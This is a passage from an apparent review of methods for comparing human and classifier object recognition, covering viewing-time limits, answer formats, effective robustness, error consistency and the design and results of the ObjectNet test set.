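People scored 92% at 200 ms and 86% at 50 ms. The best model, CoCa, which learned from images and text gathered from the web, also scored 92%. It chose from only the relevant category names, and the other models had extra training on the same categories. People at 200 ms clearly beat the three convolutional networks, which had most trouble with baskets, vases and plates. The researchers had included these three categories because such networks did badly on them, without considering how people did, so a different mix of categories would change the average gap.

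In the second experiment, people typed one word for the object that stood out to them instead of choosing from the list. They saw either the full photograph or a version cropped to a box around the object. One group of 25 saw each picture for 50 ms, and another group looked for as long as they wanted. The models had no extra training and chose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

| Viewer | Isolated object | Full photograph |
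|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 96% | 94% |
| People, 50 ms | 83% | 71% |
| CoCa | 75% | 70% |

On full photographs, CoCa matches people who had 50 ms to look and scores 24 points below people who had no time limit. Showing the full photograph instead of the cropped one lowered people's scores by 2 points when they could look freely and by 12 points at 50 ms, while CoCa's fell by 5. An experimenter could therefore conclude that clutter harms machines more than people, or the reverse, depending on the viewing time. At 50 ms, people had particular difficulty with helmets, which they often called balls, bowls, mugs or plates. The researchers suggest that people rely on rough shape and size at such short exposures, and that an unexpected setting then adds to the confusion. In 43.7% of the full photographs, the object appeared against an unlikely background, such as a plate on a bed.

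Typed answers also need a marking scheme. The Plymouth researchers corrected spelling, accepted "television" for "tv", and reduced "vase and flowers" to "vase". Without such rules, people would have lost marks for spelling or word choice. The instruction to name whatever stood out may still have lowered their scores, since a person who recognised a vase on a sofa but typed "sofa" would have been marked wrong.

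Comparing the second and third experiments shows the effect of the answer format most clearly. The third used the same set of photographs at 50 ms but gave people nine names to choose from. They scored 86%, compared with 71% when people typed their answers in the second. CoCa went from 70% with 1,000 labels to 92% with nine. The short list therefore added about 15 points for people and 22 for the model, turning a near tie into a clear lead for CoCa. The comparison isn't exact, because the third experiment was run online and the second in the laboratory.

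The researchers had filtered the photographs. For the first experiment they dropped images in which the object was blurred, partly hidden, cut off by the frame or displaced from the centre by another object. For the other two they kept only images that eight volunteers had all named the same way. This is a sensible way to satisfy the recognition condition, but it removes a large share of the difficult images. If each volunteer independently has a 95% chance of naming an object correctly, the probability that all eight do so is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If the chance is 70%, it falls to about 6%. The scores of 94% and 96% therefore describe people's accuracy on photographs already known to be easy to name, and probably overstate how well they would do on an unfiltered sample from ObjectNet.

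*SATBench* (2022) limited response time by making people answer at a beep, and they were less accurate than people in studies that let them answer when they were ready. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people viewing rotated objects with no time limit took 2.0 seconds on average, far longer than the exposures in most laboratory tests.

### Minimum viewing time as a scale of difficulty

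Viewing time can also serve to measure how hard a photograph is. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, define an image's minimum viewing time as the shortest exposure at which at least half of the viewers name the object correctly:

MVT(image) = the smallest t for which a(t) ≥ 1/2

The accuracy a(t) is the share of correct answers after people view an image for a time t. A photograph of a mug is easy if most people recognise it when they see it for 17 ms, and hard if most recognise it when they see it for 10 seconds but not for 250 ms.

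Mayo and colleagues took 5,000 photographs of 50 kinds of household object from ImageNet and ObjectNet and cropped each one around the object. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw each image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask. They then chose from the 50 names without a time limit. After removing faulty images, the team had 200,382 answers for 4,771 photographs, from seven people per photograph at each exposure time.

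Seven people per image are enough to describe a whole dataset but give only a rough value for a single image. An image passes at a given exposure if at least four of the seven identify it correctly, so an image that 60% of all people would recognise at that exposure still has about a 29% chance of failing. Accuracy also differed between the online workers and 12 people who repeated part of the experiment in a laboratory. At 17 ms, the laboratory group was about half as accurate, probably because many home monitors keep an image visible for longer than intended. With 10 seconds to look, the laboratory group was nearly 100% correct, about 10 points above the online workers, who may have been more distracted.

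Mayo and colleagues found that both datasets consist mostly of easy images. They estimate that nearly 90% of benchmark performance comes from images that people recognise readily. They warn that any quick process in which several annotators must agree is likely to discard hard examples, for the same reason as the Plymouth filter. Such a process favours typical pictures and drops those with awkward lighting or partly hidden objects. A classifier's average score is then a poor guide to how it performs on the images where it is most likely to fail.

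People recognised objects in ObjectNet about as easily as in ImageNet, although ObjectNet's makers set out to collect less typical photographs. The experiment's design may explain part of this similarity. Cropping removed most of the clutter, and Mayo and colleagues selected ObjectNet pictures in which the object was centred and clear after cropping, whereas they used all the ImageNet validation images for each class. The result supports the claim that the objects are equally easy to recognise once someone has found them, but doesn't show that they are equally easy to find in the original photographs.

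Classifiers are much less accurate on images that people take longer to recognise. On ObjectNet, ResNet-50 correctly named 80% of the images in the easiest group and 27% of those for which people needed the 10-second exposure. A large CLIP model fell from 97% to 70%. People in the laboratory could recognise nearly all the hardest images when they had 10 seconds, so these images still satisfy the recognition condition. A test limited to images that people recognise in 200 ms would exclude most of them and miss some of the clearest differences between people and classifiers.

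### Viewing conditions in visual question answering

Few published human scores come with enough detail for readers to judge how much the viewing conditions affected them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. Fifty-two gave no human score. Of the other 49, only one stated a time limit for the people it tested and only one gave the resolution of their screens, though the experiments themselves may have been careful.

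To find out how much this matters, Kang and colleagues tested people under four conditions. The image appeared for 80 ms or for as long as the person wanted, and the question came either only after the image or both before and after it. The main experiment used 960 two-choice questions, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the results for its 100 online participants.

| Image shown for | Question shown before the image? | Accuracy | Questions answered unanimously |
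|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | No | 66.9% | 21.6% |
| 80 ms | Yes | 68.7% | 24.2% |
| As long as wanted | No | 75.8% | 34.6% |
| As long as wanted | Yes | 81.0% | 44.8% |

Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people could look freely, but only 1.8 points at 80 ms, when they had no time to search the picture. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 scored higher than people under the hardest condition, and 6 of those also did so under the easiest. Whether the other 7 beat people therefore depended on how the people had viewed the images. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the most accurate model, scored 93.5% and beat people under every condition.

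Even the easiest condition doesn't show the best that people can do. On V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images, published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in this study scored 60.6%. The two figures come from different selections of questions and different answer formats. Kang and colleagues also note that small details may be impossible to make out at a fixed size on a screen. They recommend letting people zoom in or stating that the display limited the score.

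These results are about answering questions, which often means finding a detail or comparing two things, so the figures don't apply directly to naming objects. But the results extend the Plymouth result to current models and a much wider range of images. In object naming, the closest equivalent to seeing the question first is knowing the list of possible names before the photograph appears. People knew the list in the Plymouth forced-choice experiments and the viewing-time study, but had no list in the free-naming experiment.

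### Pooled answers and individual people

Researchers can turn the same set of answers into several different human scores. Suppose three people each name 80% of the photographs correctly, with independent mistakes. Their average accuracy is 80%. If an image counts as recognised when at least two of them are right, the score is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. If one correct answer is enough, it is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. In practice people tend to have trouble with some of the same images, which makes the gains from pooling smaller.

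The two annotators in Russakovsky and colleagues' study both labelled 204 of the ImageNet images, with error rates of 5.4% and 11.8%. Counting an image as correct if either annotator got it right lowers the error to 2.4%, about half of GoogLeNet's 4.9%. A real pair of annotators could achieve this only if they knew whose answer to trust, so the figure is more a sign that the two people made different mistakes than a fair target for a classifier.

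Majority voting can change which label counts as correct. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) asked annotators to choose the main object in 2,156 ImageNet pictures that contain several objects. In 650 of them, most annotators chose something other than the official label. If the official label for a photograph of a crowded sink is "mug" and most people answer "plate", they may still have seen the mug. Asking whether the picture contains a mug would give a different result from asking what it shows.

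The precision of these estimates also depends on the number of viewers. When the true share of correct answers is one half, the standard error is about 20 percentage points with six viewers and about 4 with the 134 viewers per image in the VisAlign study. Kang and colleagues had four to nine online answers per question in each condition, and they caution that this limits what their majority answers can show about any single model. A handful of viewers can show whether most people recognise a particular image only if nearly all of those viewers agree.

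Averages also hide differences between people. In the third Plymouth experiment, 398 people sorted 270 photographs into nine categories after seeing each for 50 ms, solved anagrams for five minutes, and then sorted the photographs again. The average score was 86.2% the first time, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, and 85.2% the second time. A classifier scoring 80% would therefore be below average but would probably outscore many individuals. Most people answered consistently across the two sessions. The median kappa between a person's sessions was 0.85, and 287 of the 398 had what the researchers call substantial or near-perfect agreement. Some had hardly any agreement, which may be due more to poor attention online than to poor eyesight.

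The researchers then asked whether people find the same categories difficult. For each person, they compared accuracy on all 36 pairs of categories and counted a pair as unequal if the scores differed by more than 30 percentage points. In the first session, 65% of people had no unequal pairs. That session produced 103 different patterns of equal and unequal pairs, mostly involving helmets. In the second session, the number of patterns fell to 71, and 60% of people had the same pattern as before.

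CoCa was the only model with no unequal pairs, and the researchers take this as a sign that it is closer to how individual people categorise objects. This is weak evidence because the 30-point threshold is so wide. A model that averages 92% over nine categories will match the most common human pattern as long as it doesn't do very badly on any of them. This is a useful property that the other models lacked, but a model could have it and still recognise objects quite differently from people.

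### Equal limits for people and machines

The Plymouth researchers limited people's viewing time partly because of an argument by Firestone in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Firestone borrows a distinction from psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it shows in a particular test. Someone who knows what a mug looks like may fail to name one after a 50 ms glimpse. A network may likewise recognise the mug but be marked wrong because the official label refers to the plate beside it. Neither failure reveals much about competence. Firestone therefore wants researchers to put comparable constraints on people and machines, so that any remaining differences are more likely to reflect competence.

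*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes tests with the smallest recognisable crops of an image. A crop qualifies if the observer identifies it correctly at least half of the time, but less than half of the time after its size or resolution is cut by a further 20%. The researchers applied this rule to a neural network by searching for the crops that worked best for the network. Crops that suit human vision may lack the details a network relies on, so applying the same rule to people and networks can be fairer than showing them the same crops.

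*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics compare machines with an idealised person, a bias it calls "anthropofabulation", and that researchers have examined machscores far more sceptically than the human scores beside them. ImageNet gives some support to this, because an ordinary person would do much worse on its 1,000 classes than the human error rate of 5.1% suggests.

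The main objection to restricting people in these tests is that they face no such restrictions in the settings where classifiers are used. A person washing up can look at a half-hidden mug for several seconds, move their head and look again. The owner of a robot that does the same job will want to compare it with that person, not with someone who saw the sink for 50 ms. In Gordon's news article *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), Jesse Cummings, a lead author of the viewing-time study, goes further and wants models to recognise any image, perhaps especially those that people find hard.

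It is also unclear what time limit would be equal for people and models. Mayo and colleagues note that most models have no direct counterpart to viewing time, since they pass each image through a fixed series of layers. The case for 200 ms assumes that the brain also processes images mostly in one direction during that period, which the Plymouth researchers themselves describe only as likely. Matching the answer format is much easier to justify. Giving people and models the same images, list of names and marking rules removes an accidental difference without making either worse at seeing, and Kang and colleagues recommend it for every comparison.

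The right viewing time depends on the experiment's purpose. Brief exposures suit research on whether networks resemble the early, rapid stages of human vision. The non-expert human standard is meant to test whether a photograph contains enough information for ordinary people to name the object, so people should be able to look for as long as they like. Someone who fails only because the picture vanished too soon provides no evidence that the information was missing. For visual questions, Kang and colleagues similarly recommend unlimited viewing as the standard reference and brief exposures as an additional diagnostic test.

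## How a classifier is scored against people

To score a classifier against people, researchers have both name the objects in the same photographs. The simplest scores compare how many answers each got right. Stricter scores measure whether people and the classifier made mistakes on the same photographs, because a classifier can be as accurate as people overall and still fail on images that everyone recognises.

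### Accuracy gaps and accuracy drops

The accuracy gap is people's accuracy minus the classifier's accuracy on the same images. If people correctly name 95% of a set of mugs in sinks and a classifier names 80%, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap changes with the viewing time and the form of the answer, and it doesn't show which photographs caused the mistakes. The relative increase in errors from a given fall in accuracy also depends on the starting accuracy. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of errors, whereas a fall from 60% to 58% increases it by only 5%.

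The accuracy drop is a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images minus its accuracy on shifted ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two models whose ranking depends on whether they are scored by accuracy drop or by accuracy on shifted images. Model A falls from 80% to 75%, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it has lost 14 percentage points and A only 5. Taori and colleagues would call A the more robust model.

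A drop in accuracy between two sets of images is meaningful only if both have the same classes and equally reliable labels. Taori and colleagues therefore cut ImageNet down to the classes in each shifted set, and chose shifted sets whose labels people had reviewed. Even then, a poor classifier can have a small drop, since one that guesses at random is about equally accurate on both sets.

### Effective robustness

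To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues asked whether a model does better on shifted images than other models with the same ordinary accuracy. The clearest pattern came from ImageNetV2, the repeat of ImageNet's test set. They took 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet's competition images without any special technique for robustness, and plotted each model's accuracy on the two test sets. All 78 were less accurate on ImageNetV2. After a logit transformation of both accuracies, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, which accounted for nearly all the variation (r² = 1.00). A newer design therefore did better on ImageNetV2 by about as much as its higher ImageNet score predicted. Trained human labellers did about equally well on both sets.

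The fitted line gives a predicted accuracy β on the shifted images for any ordinary accuracy x:

logit β(x) = w × logit(x) + b

The effective robustness ρ of a model is what remains after subtracting the prediction:

ρ = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and b = −0.62. A model that scores 76% on ordinary images has a logit of 1.15, so its predicted logit is 0.53, or 63% accuracy. If it scores 70%, its effective robustness is +7 points. On the same hypothetical line, model A's predicted accuracy is 68% and model B's is 83%, so A's effective robustness is +7 points and B's is −7 points.

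A technique can raise effective robustness and still make a model less accurate on shifted images, if it lowers ordinary accuracy enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images when a technique is applied to a model. One such technique is adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on two sets of video frames, counting the worst answer among nearly identical neighbouring frames. On one set, the networks did 6.7 points better than the line predicted, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points on average.

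The study tested 204 models in 213 conditions and produced about a billion predictions. Seven of the shifts were natural, using unmodified photographs or video frames. The others were synthetic, such as added noise, blur, simulated fog and transferred painting styles. Robustness to the synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to the natural ones. Only training on more diverse data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. More data alone wasn't enough, since a network trained on 300 million images from Google scored −0.2.

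Those results describe the models of 2020, before CLIP. CLIP-type models later appeared to have far larger gains, but Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that much of this came from the choice of "ordinary" images. Researchers had used ImageNet for every model, although CLIP-type models hadn't trained on it. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs. The YFCC models generally seemed more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust when held-out YFCC images were used instead. Each group scored low on ordinary images from the dataset it hadn't trained on, which lowered its predicted score on the shifted images and made that prediction easier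 to exceed.

They corrected for this by predicting shifted accuracy from both ordinary accuracies, x and y:

logit β(x, y) = w_x × logit(x) + w_y × logit(y) + b

They also trained 14 models on LAION, another collection of web images with text. Across four shifted sets, the average effective robustness of these models was 6.0 points when ImageNet was the only ordinary test and 0.0 when both ordinary tests were used. The average for the YFCC models fell from 2.6 to 0.8 points. The LAION models kept a gain of 1.8 points on ObjectNet.

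These models remain just as accurate on the shifted images after the correction, but it suggests that diverse data helps mainly by making more kinds of image familiar. It gives little evidence that such data teaches a general ability to handle new kinds. The method also has practical limits. Shi and colleagues generated the labels for the web test images automatically from captions, and outsiders can't do the calculation when developers keep their training data private, because it requires knowing what each model trained on.

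Effective robustness is also a poor measure of how close a model is to people. On the invented line, the model that falls from 76% to 70% has an effective robustness of +7 points. A person who scores 96% on both sets gets only +3, because the line predicts 93% for them.

### Error consistency

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) adapts Cohen's kappa, an established measure of agreement between raters, to test whether people and networks fail on the same images. The method counts how often two observers are both right or both wrong about an image.

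Suppose a person and a model both name the objects in 100 photographs. The person gets 90 right and the model gets 80. They are both right on 76 and both wrong on 6, so their observed agreement is 0.82. This sounds high, but two accurate observers will often both be right by chance. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

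where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that would be possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means both observers fail on exactly the same images. Zero means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less. The calculation ignores which wrong label each observer gives, so if a person calls a mug a plate and the model calls it a helmet, they count as agreeing.

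*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) shows that when kappa compares a model with a group of people, it is a rescaled covariance between the model's successes and the share of people who get each image right. It therefore measures how far the model tends to fail on the images that more people get wrong. Similar errors are necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model recognises objects the way people do. Geirhos and colleagues give the analogy of two sorting programs that always produce the same list by different steps.

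People don't all fail on the same images, partly because some of their errors come from guesses and lapses of attention. The average kappa between people therefore serves as the ceiling for a model, since a model that reaches it is as consistent with a person as another person would be. In one of the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored slightly higher, at 0.080. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

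The ceiling is an average over people who differ from one another. Among the ten people whose answers Athreya and Malladi used, kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 between pairs. The ceiling also depends on the viewing conditions. In the visual-question experiment by Kang and colleagues, the mean kappa between one person and the majority of the others was 0.37 after an 80 ms glimpse, and 0.63 when people knew the question beforehand and could look for as long as they wanted. A model with a kappa of 0.4 could therefore seem fully human-like or well short of it, depending on how the experimenter tested the people.

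Unequal accuracy also limits kappa, even though the formula corrects for chance. In the worked example, the model makes 20 errors and the person makes 10. Even if the model failed on all ten images that the person got wrong, it would still make ten errors that the person didn't, so agreement could be no higher than 0.90 and kappa no higher than 0.62. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that in many published comparisons, people's accuracies were closer to one another's than to the models', so kappa could be higher between two people than between a person and a model. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes part of the low agreement between people and models to their different accuracies.

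According to Klein and colleagues, two equally accurate observers would have a kappa of 0.33 if one copied the other's success or failure on a third of the images and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

They also prove that if one observer makes no errors, kappa is zero however accurate the other is. This is a serious limitation for the non-expert human standard, which relies on photographs chosen because people can recognise them. When everyone names the images correctly, there are no human errors for a model to share. Klein and colleagues advise aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, staying below 90%, and collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer. With 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for kappa can still be about 0.2 wide.

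### People and networks on distorted images

The largest comparisons of this kind come from a laboratory in Tübingen, Germany. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), people sorted images into 16 everyday categories such as dog, chair and clock. They saw each image for 200 ms, followed by a noise mask. The experiments covered 12 kinds of image alteration and 82,880 trials.

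Three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet did about as well as people when the pictures lost their colour or had false colours. People were more accurate on the other distortions, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation of the whole picture. As the distortions grew stronger, the networks also chose certain categories more often, while people's answers stayed spread fairly evenly across all 16.

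Training networks on one distortion closed their gap with people on that distortion but helped little with others. A network trained on images with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, recognised such images better than people did. Another network, trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance level on uniform noise, even though the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

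In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues used the same 12 alterations and added five image sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, painting styles, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The data covered 90 participants and 85,120 trials, again with 200 ms exposures. This time several people saw the same images, so their errors could be compared image by image. That had been impossible in 2018 because different people had seen different images.

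The researchers tested 52 models, and the best now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets. The largest improvement came from training on 14 million to 940 million images instead of about one million. On average, a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained with 300 million extra images, beat people by a wide margin.

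Their errors still differed from people's. Noisy Student had one of the lower error consistencies in the study despite its high accuracy. CLIP had the highest of any model but remained well below the human ceiling. The raw share of images that people and models both got right or both got wrong is a poor measure of this difference because it rises with accuracy. Two observers who are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never fail on the same one. Geirhos and colleagues also reported the squared difference in accuracy, which penalises a model as much for being more accurate than people as for being less accurate.

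On 12 of the 17 sets, including those with noise, low contrast and rotation, the leading models were more accurate than people, but greater accuracy didn't bring more human-like errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and pictures with conflicting shape and texture), people were still ahead, and the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled people's. The second pattern may be partly arithmetic, because a model that starts below people and improves gets closer to their accuracy, which allows a higher kappa.

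Klein and colleagues later recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the models, but the ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The experiments had typically used only four to six people for each kind of distortion.

Classifiers improved on distorted images between 2018 and 2021, but a 200 ms viewing limit probably lowered the human scores. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) gave people 2.5 seconds to view each image and used six new distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small pictures or covering it with stickers. It collected 11,400 trials from 19 people and tested 58 models. The best model roughly matched the best person on three distortions and was far more accurate on the other three, although people still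 did better on the strongest version of one of them. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to about 0.4, much as it had for older models.

More time therefore didn't restore people's lead. However, Li and colleagues had set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. A model that succeeds where most people can't name the object exceeds the non-expert human standard, but its success doesn't show whether it can handle everything that people recognise easily.

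In the newest results, Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten people, who had seen each silhouette for only 200 ms. Only four of the 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also reached the human ceiling, a kappa of 0.489. The other 30 had a median kappa of 78% of the ceiling. A model can evidently be more accurate than people and as consistent with them as they are with one another, though the sample is small and a silhouette contains no background or clutter.

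### Equal accuracy with different failures

The scores can disagree. In an invented example, three people and a classifier name the objects in 100 photographs of household objects in odd places, and each gets 90 right. Each person misses a different six of the 18 photographs in the second row.

| How the people did | Photographs | Named correctly by each person | Named correctly by the classifier |
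|---|---|---|---|
| All three were right | 78 | 78 | 68 |
| Exactly one was wrong | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| All three were wrong | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 |

The accuracy gap is zero. If the classifier scored 92% on ordinary photographs, its drop is 2 points. The line from the earlier example predicts 86%, so the classifier's effective robustness is +4 points. All three scores look good, but the classifier failed on ten photographs that every person recognised.

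Error consistency, measured by kappa, shows the difference. Each person got ten of the 100 photographs wrong. The classifier also got ten wrong, but none that any person missed, so it agrees with each person on 80 photographs. Chance alone would give 82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. Any two of the people agree on 88 photographs, which gives a kappa of 0.33.

But a classifier can have a low kappa without failing on easy images. One that named all 100 photographs correctly would have a kappa of zero with every person, even though it met the human standard. A more direct check is to score the classifier only on the 78 photographs that all three people recognised. The classifier in this example gets 68 right, or 87%, which is 13 points below the people's 100%. This check requires several viewers for each photograph, and the result depends on how many of them must be right.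 If two out of three are enough, 96 photographs qualify and the classifier's score rises to 90%.

Kang and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in their visual-question data. One of their 20 models missed 353 questions that most people had answered correctly when they knew the question in advance and had unlimited time. But the better models had few such failures in common. Of 518 questions that people had answered correctly under those conditions, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models that generate written answers.

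## ObjectNet: household objects photographed in unusual ways

ObjectNet is the clearest example of a test that judges classifiers by what non-experts can recognise. Barbu and colleagues, most of them at MIT, released it in 2019 as a test set of 50,000 photographs of common household objects. Most image collections are made by labelling existing pictures, but the ObjectNet team chose the object, room and angles first, then paid people to take the photographs.

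ObjectNet borrows the idea of controls from experimental science. Varying the room independently of the object helps stop a classifier from using kitchens to recognise mugs, because the room then carries almost no information about the label. Collecting more photographs from the same source doesn't help, because mugs will still tend to appear in kitchens.

### Posing objects at home

The team listed 420 household objects. They dropped 55 that were hard to move, unsafe, private, alive or confusing (people couldn't agree on what an armband is), and 52 that too few people own, such as golf clubs. That left 313 classes, including mugs, plates and teapots.

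Workers on Mechanical Turk took the photographs in their own homes. Each worker received ten object names and picked one they had available, or asked for ten more. The team offered common objects less often so that they wouldn't outnumber the rest. A program then randomly assigned the worker a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a camera angle (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side), and one of 50 object rotations spread around a sphere.

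These choices make 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 combinations. An average class has about 160 photographs, which can cover little more than a quarter of those combinations. ObjectNet can therefore show how well a classifier handles this variety in general, but not how well it recognises mugs in a particular pose and room.

Workers followed the instructions on their phones. They read a description of the object in one to four words. Except for rough sketches of forks and spoons, they saw no example pictures, because these would have steered them towards one style of object. The screen showed a box with faces labelled to match the object's sides, such as the front and top of a chair. One animation turned the box from the object's usual position into the required one, and another showed where to hold the phone. The box then stayed on the camera view so that workers could line up the object with it, which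 they did to within about 20 degrees. Nobody told them how to keep an object in position, such as a mug balanced on its rim, so some propped objects up and others held them. Each photograph took about a minute and a half, or about 25 cents' worth of work at the average pay of $10 an hour.

### Why checkers kept the hard photographs

The team received 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and discarded almost half. About 23% were photographs of a screen, which workers had taken because they didn't own the object. Another 20% came from places where many Mechanical Turk workers share the same rooms, so the same backgrounds would have repeated. In about 10%, the object was in the wrong room or the picture showed a face or other private information. Some images had more than one of these faults. In a short interview published with the paper, Barbu and colleagues said that stopping workers from gaming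 the system was one of the hardest parts of the project.

People checked every image by hand. They were told to reject only clear violations, to avoid filling the test with pictures that people find easy.

When a checker couldn't make out the object in a photograph, Barbu and colleagues relied on the photographer for the label. Workers who understood the task did it almost perfectly, and those who didn't got nearly every trial wrong, so a worker's clear photographs are good evidence of whether the unclear ones are labelled correctly. But the label then records what the worker was holding, which a viewer may not be able to recognise. ObjectNet's images are novel by design for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but most, not all, of them meet the recognition condition. A photograph of a mug's flat underside could pass the checks and still be an unfair test, because people might not recognise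 the mug.

### No training images, and a red border

Barbu and colleagues released no training images with ObjectNet, to avoid links between training and test images that large models can exploit and people can't detect. They also point out that people can easily recognise objects in a new set of pictures without practising on it.

According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), anyone may use ObjectNet's images under a standard Creative Commons licence with two extra conditions. Nobody may use the dataset to tune the parameters of any model, and anyone who posts one of its images on the web must include the image's red border.

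The border is one pixel wide, and testers remove it before giving the image to a classifier. It is meant to reveal when images from one dataset end up in another. Barbu and colleagues mention a well-known collection of bird photographs that turned out to overlap with ImageNet, which put some published results in doubt. Because the marked images are online, researchers can use a reverse image search to check whether a training set contains any of them. But the border can't prevent copying, and it only helps if developers look for it in the billions of pictures they now gather from the web.

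### The 2019 results

Barbu and colleagues tested six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). They used only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, so that each network had a label for every object. Both top-1 and top-5 accuracy were 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same classes in ImageNet. The team had expected the networks to do worse than people, but had not expected such a large drop.

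ResNet-152, a larger version of ResNet-50, named 29% of the objects correctly. It recognised 60 to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% of plates, pitchers and French presses.

The researchers then looked at which conditions lowered ResNet-152's accuracy most. Accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for the room, 20 for the object's rotation and 15 for the camera angle. They concluded that these three factors account for much of the overall drop, and reported that accuracy returned most of the way to the ImageNet level when they kept only the more favourable conditions.

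These differences are less informative than they look, because they come from ranking the conditions separately for each class, from highest accuracy to lowest, and then averaging the ranked results across classes. Ranking produces a gap even when the conditions make no difference. A class with 160 photographs has about 40 for each of the four rooms. If the network's true accuracy were 29% in every room, chance alone would put the best room about 15 points above the worst, on average. For the three camera angles, with about 53 photographs each, the gap would be about 10 points. Chance produces smaller gaps in classes where accuracy is close to zero, so some of the reported difference is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the published spreads. Selecting the favourable conditions after seeing the results has the same weakness.

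The overall drop of 40 to 45 points doesn't depend on any ranking, and chance can't explain it. ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in their cameras, lighting and surroundings as well as in the three planned conditions, so the drop combines the effects of several changes. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) attributes part of it to the surroundings, because networks did much better on images cropped to the object.

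### Retraining the last layer

The networks may have failed only because their training images included few phone photos or dim bathrooms. If so, a few examples should fix the problem. To test this, Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the dataset's images.

| ObjectNet images per class used in training | Top-1, 113 shared classes | Top-1, all 313 classes |
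|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | Not applicable |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Training on eight ObjectNet images per class raised ResNet-152's accuracy on the shared classes by 10 points. Barbu and colleagues contrast this with a gain of about 37 points from the same number of images per class in a survey of 11 other datasets. The comparison is loose, because the survey's gains seem to start from a single training image per class, whereas ResNet-152 had already learned the 113 classes from ImageNet's photographs and had less to gain. It is more persuasive that the model still misclassified half of the objects after training on 64 images per class.

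The experiment shows that a network can't overcome ObjectNet's difficulty just by learning a superficial trait from a handful of pictures. Because only the last layer was retrained, it leaves open whether networks can learn to handle such pictures. If the earlier layers give a mug seen from above almost the same features as a bowl, retraining the last layer won't separate the two.

### The human figure of 95%

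In a single sentence of the paper's discussion, Barbu and colleagues report the preliminary result that seven annotators scored around 95% when asked which objects were present in a scene. They don't give the number of images, the viewing time or any list of names the annotators chose from. They also don't say whether the figure covers all 313 classes or only the 113 used to test the networks.

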